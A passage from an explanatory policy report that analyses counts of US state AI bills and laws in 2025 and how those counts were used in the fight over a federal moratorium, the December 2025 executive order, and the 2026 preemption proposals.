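|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 19 | 14% |
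| Creates no duties, such as a study or task force | 26 | 19% |
| Places duties on private developers or users of AI | 26 | 19% |

The 19% depends heavily on the deepfake laws, most of which target the people who make or share the images. Without them, 26 of 71 laws bind companies, or 37%. The deepfake laws alone could explain why the 19% is lower than the Future of Privacy Forum's figure of about 30% for the bills on NCSL's list, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that bills binding companies were less likely to pass.

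MultiState's 26 laws come from 13 states, and California enacted eight of them. At least six of the 26, five from California and one from Illinois, became law after NCSL's July count. So by MultiState's test, at most 20 of NCSL's roughly 100 measures could have bound private companies, unless NCSL's list includes such laws that MultiState missed.

The 26 laws also vary greatly in how much they require. Utah's SB 332 only extends an existing disclosure law. Oregon's HB 2748 bars AI systems from using nurses' titles. New Mexico's HB 178 directs the state's nursing board to write standards for AI, so any further duty depends on what the board decides. SB 53, by contrast, creates a continuing compliance program, but only for a few very large companies.

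The Future of Privacy Forum's October list includes only bills that directly affect industry. Of the nine that were still awaiting a governor's decision, six became law: the RAISE Act and California's SB 53, SB 243, AB 316, AB 489 and AB 853. AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, AB 489 bars AI from posing as a licensed health professional, and AB 853 concerns labels in AI-generated content.

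Newsom vetoed the other three: SB 11, on digital replicas of people (Steptoe, 2025); SB 7, on automated decisions at work; and AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots. The bills he signed, together with the 11 that governors had already signed, bring the final count on the Forum's list to 17 laws out of 210 bills, or 8%.

The two lists share only 12 laws. Another 14 appear only on MultiState's list, including the three on health insurance, and five appear only on the Forum's. Of those five, one is the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed when MultiState published its analysis. Another is Arkansas's HB 1876, which settles who owns AI-generated content but places no specific requirements on companies. A third, Utah's SB 226, reduces the burden on business by narrowing an existing disclosure duty to high-risk interactions.

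Together the lists contain 31 laws, about a fifth of the 144 that MultiState counted for the whole year. Thirty-one is a high estimate of the number of AI laws enacted in 2025 that bind companies, because some of the laws listed impose no new duty.

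## How bill counts were used in the fight over a federal moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the year's main tax and spending bill. Supporters cited more than 1,000 state AI bills as proof that companies faced a patchwork of rules, while NCSL, which opposed the moratorium, cited about 550 as proof that the states were leading.

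### What the moratorium would have stopped

The moratorium's text barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Two of its most active supporters were Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. According to Frazier and Thierer's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), an automated decision system was any system that used AI, statistical modeling or just data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced or replaced a human decision. The moratorium could therefore have applied to laws on simple scoring formulas with no AI in them.

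The text let states keep enforcing some laws:

- laws that mainly remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it
- laws that mainly streamline licensing, permitting, zoning and similar procedures to speed up adoption
- laws that place no substantive requirements on AI, or only ones that federal law demands or that apply equally to comparable non-AI systems
- reasonable, cost-based fees and bonds that treat AI like comparable systems

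In *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, NCSL's technology lobbyist, Tabin (2025), adds an exception for laws with criminal penalties, such as those against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

These exceptions would have spared many of the bills that both sides counted. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) predicted that the moratorium would block Colorado's SB 205 and rules on chatbot disclosure. It predicted that Utah's sandbox would survive, along with many deepfake laws, because those laws punish people who spread fake images and place no duties on the model's developer. Bills that only set up a task force would also have survived. The law firm Goodwin therefore overstated the moratorium's effect in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), which said it would have stopped more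 than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills".

### The Byrd Rule and the Senate vote

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. The moratorium's sponsors avoided that requirement by using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is meant for taxes and spending. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a senator can object to any part of a reconciliation bill that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether the provision breaks the rule, and keeping one that does takes 60 votes.

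The House committee linked the moratorium to the budget by attaching it to $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize its systems with commercial AI. Opponents replied that the moratorium's main purpose was still to limit the states. Supporters argued that a uniform national market would bring economic growth and so raise federal tax revenue.

The committee approved the text on May 14, and the full House passed the bill on May 22. The Senate version tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states federal money for internet access. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, a margin that IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* also reports.

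That vote is poor evidence of how many senators oppose preemption. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, attributes the defeat to how the sponsors drafted the proposal to fit the reconciliation rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, soon pledged to bring the idea back.

### NCSL's letters and testimony

NCSL wrote to the House committee on May 13, the day before the committee voted. It asked members to remove the moratorium and warned that the text could violate the Byrd Rule, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). In a press release the next day, NCSL said that states had "been at the forefront of AI regulation" and cited as evidence the count from its web page, about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states.

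This evidence was weak for the same reason as the supporters' figure. It showed that legislators were interested in AI, but it didn't show that states regulated it well.

Tabin made a more detailed case on May 21 in testimony to a Vermont House committee. She cited no bill count and focused on the laws that states might be unable to enforce, such as those on algorithmic bias, disclosure and fraud against older people. She also listed deepfake bans, many of which would probably have survived the moratorium. She based NCSL's position on a resolution that its members had approved unanimously in August 2024. The resolution called for federal law to set a strong baseline of protections and let states add to it.

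On June 24, NCSL's president, Utah state senator Wayne Harper, and its executive committee urged every US senator to reject the moratorium. In its press release, NCSL (2025) also objected to the broadband condition and again gave no bill count.

NCSL was supplying data on a question on which it was also lobbying, and readers could easily miss this. Privacy Daily described NCSL as a bipartisan organization that does research for legislators, in the same sentence that reported its lobbying letter. Even so, NCSL's count was little more than half the number its opponents were using.

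### Where "1,000 bills" came from

*1,000 AI Bills*, a May 9 article by Frazier and Thierer (2025), was an early and influential use of the rival figure. They wrote that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day, and that the "vast majority" were state bills. They did not name a tracker as the source.

Members of Congress were citing the figure within two weeks. At a House subcommittee hearing on May 21, Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, cited over 1,000 AI bills since January as he described a "patchwork of state AI laws rapidly taking shape" (transcript: Hendrix 2025, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*). *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations* (Gross 2025) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used the number to argue that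 Congress had to act quickly. Gross describes it as more than 1,000 state "laws", but it was a count of bills.

Thierer repeated the figure in his written testimony for the same hearing and cited a February 13 blog post by the policy analyst Dean Ball in a footnote. That post could not have counted bills through May, but the footnote may have been meant to support only the second half of his sentence, which said that many of the bills took a "top-down, bureaucratic approach". The Washington Times (2025) attributed the figure to an unnamed analysis that the House committee had reviewed.

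MultiState is the most likely source of Frazier and Thierer's figure of 1,000 bills. Its tracker had 1,009 AI-related bills in mid-May, which matches their claim in both size and date, although MultiState's were all state bills and theirs included some from elsewhere. NCSL is an unlikely source because it was still publishing a total of about 550 and did not report roughly 1,000 until the autumn.

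MultiState counted deepfake bills that NCSL's page left out, and NCSL's total was almost two months old, so the difference between 550 and 1,000 was no sign that either side had made up its number.

### Testing the case for preemption

The supporters' argument can be set out in four steps:

1. States have introduced over 1,000 AI bills.
2. Many of those bills would regulate AI companies.
3. The resulting laws would conflict.
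4. Congress should therefore stop the states from enforcing them.

The bill count is sound only if "AI bill" is defined loosely. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the bills during the moratorium fight and concluded that roughly 40% were not really about AI. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland 2025), an analysis for the Consumer Federation of America, compared the count with the nearly 250,000 bills that states had introduced on all subjects in the previous legislative year, of which 1,000 would be only 0.4%. This comparison is correct but mostly beside the point, because the number of bills on other subjects doesn't make it easier for a company to comply with 50 AI laws.

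Adler estimated that about 90% of the bills truly about AI placed no specific requirements on AI developers. Combined with his estimate of how many bills were truly about AI, that leaves about 60 of every 1,000 that would. He thought that at most 40 or so a year would matter for frontier AI development, and that the vast majority of those would fail. Ball, whose post Thierer had cited, also found only a few dozen substantive bills among the 1,000, according to Winters and Weiland.

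The Future of Privacy Forum found that about 30% of the bills on NCSL's list had duties for industry, or around 300 per 1,000. That is much higher than Adler's estimate, but Adler counted requirements on developers, while the Forum also counted duties on companies that use AI, such as insurers and employers.

Adler's estimate is the better test of the claim that state laws would hold back leading AI developers in a race with China. Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that differing state laws would raise legal costs for small businesses that use AI, and the Forum's estimate is the better test of that argument. Neither estimate supports Frazier and Thierer's statement that "most state AI bills look to preemptively regulate in some fashion".

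Supporters of the moratorium offered less evidence that state AI laws would conflict than they did for the number of bills. Only about one AI bill in ten passed in 2025, and at most 31 of the new laws listed by MultiState and the Forum imposed requirements on companies. Adler asked critics to identify actual contradictions between the bills instead of using a large total to imply them.

Laws can also differ without contradicting each other. For example, New York's deadline for reporting most safety incidents will be shorter than California's, so a developer that meets New York's will also meet California's. The developer will still have to file two reports and pay lawyers to follow two statutes.

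Industry representatives mainly worried about the cost of complying with different laws across the country. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that a patchwork of burdensome state rules would be "quite bad". Morgan Stevens of The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, told S&P Global that "the cumulative effect of 50 different frameworks" would be costly even if some states passed permissive laws. According to IAPP, OpenAI's lawyer Ben Rossen said that companies could manage differing state privacy laws because those laws share concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would be as consistent.

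The stronger reply is that a single large state can set rules for the whole country, a problem Thierer calls the "Sacramento Effect". Frazier and Thierer wrote that SB 1047, the safety bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have let California "extraterritorially dictate AI development across the nation", because many leading models come from there. In their guide to the moratorium, they argued that New York's RAISE Act and one Illinois bill "alone" would subject developers to separate reporting rules and outside audits.

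Winters and Weiland disputed that large Democratic states were in charge. Using Vanderbilt's database, they found that 136 of the 219 AI laws signed in 2025, or 62%, came from states that Donald Trump had won in 2024. California ranked only 12th. However, the database was last updated on August 11, before California's governor signed that autumn's AI bills. By MultiState's later count, California enacted eight of the 26 laws that bind private companies, more than its rank of 12th would suggest. The 62% figure shows that preemption could override many Republican legislatures, but it doesn't refute the argument about California, because a law on how a state agency uses AI counts the same as SB 53.

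Events since then support part of the supporters' reply. Three states now have frontier laws that can affect developers nationwide. But New York's law closely follows California's, and only Illinois's adds independent audits, so the laws conflict less than Frazier and Thierer predicted. The supporters' argument also doesn't need the large bill count, since two or three such laws would be enough to support it.

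A later argument relied on what the bills would do. In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* conceded that the vast majority of the 2025 measures were harmless. It argued that the new sessions were different because they had many substantive bills and several competing approaches to subjects such as algorithmic pricing and transparency. Competing substantive bills are better evidence of a coming patchwork than the 2025 total.

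Even if state AI laws conflict, it does not follow that Congress should block them before it has a replacement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed at the May hearing that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but she opposed the moratorium because she thought it would give Congress another reason not to act. Obernolte expected the opposite effect. He said that states' attachment to their own frameworks was preventing a federal law. "No one wants this to be 10 years, right?" he said, explaining that the ten-year term was meant to get everyone to negotiate.

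Supporters also denied that the moratorium would leave people unprotected, since general consumer protection, civil rights and product liability laws would still cover AI. They cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress blocked some state taxes on internet commerce without creating a federal tax to replace them. The act shows that Congress can preempt state law without replacing it, but it is less useful for judging whether general laws are enough for AI, which was the main disagreement.

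Others based the case on the Constitution. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They added that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to pass sweeping laws instead. Under this division, states could keep many of their deepfake and fraud laws, and the dispute would be mainly about rules for developing AI.

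### The executive order of December 2025

House Republicans tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill. The same week, the White House circulated a draft executive order that referred to "over 1,000 AI bills that threaten to undermine" innovation (Hendrix, 2025). The White House delayed the order amid opposition, including from Republicans in Congress (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and Congress again failed to pass a moratorium.

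President Trump signed a revised order on December 11. The final text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaves out the bill count and directs federal agencies to act against state laws in several ways:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Department of Commerce must identify "onerous" state laws. States that have them lose access to BEAD money that is not for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
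- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. That draft could not override lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI. These limits would protect many of the bills in the trackers' totals. MultiState (2025) pointed out that the order cannot preempt state laws without action by Congress.

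The publicity still used the bill count. The White House said in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that legislatures had introduced over 1,000 bills, "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". A bill creates none of these unless it becomes law. FedScoop reported that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said at the signing that over 1,000 bills were currently going through state legislatures. By then, most sessions had ended and many of the bills had failed.

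Sacks later raised the figure to 1,200. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, responded by citing MultiState's finding that only 26 of the year's AI laws directly regulated AI companies. This was one of the best replies to the supporters' number, which had probably also come from MultiState.

### Preemption in 2026

The administration kept pressing the states without a new statute. On March 20, 2026, it published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws such as Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

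Colorado had already backed away from its original AI act. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI went to court over the act, the governor signed a replacement on May 14 based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No court had ruled by then, so the change did not settle whether the administration's legal theory was correct.

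In Congress, Obernolte partnered with Trahan, who had called the 2025 moratorium a giveaway to the technology industry. In June 2026 they released a draft that would preempt some state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would have left much of existing state AI law in place, according to Goodwin (2026).

Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is also much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and conditions on their own purchases. The bill targets the subjects covered by the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it would not affect most of the 1,000 bills of 2025.

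On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal law. NCSL's members had asked for something similar in their August 2024 resolution. It is still unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but the president could still veto a bill they favor. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. As of late November 2026, Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor the FRONTIER Act.
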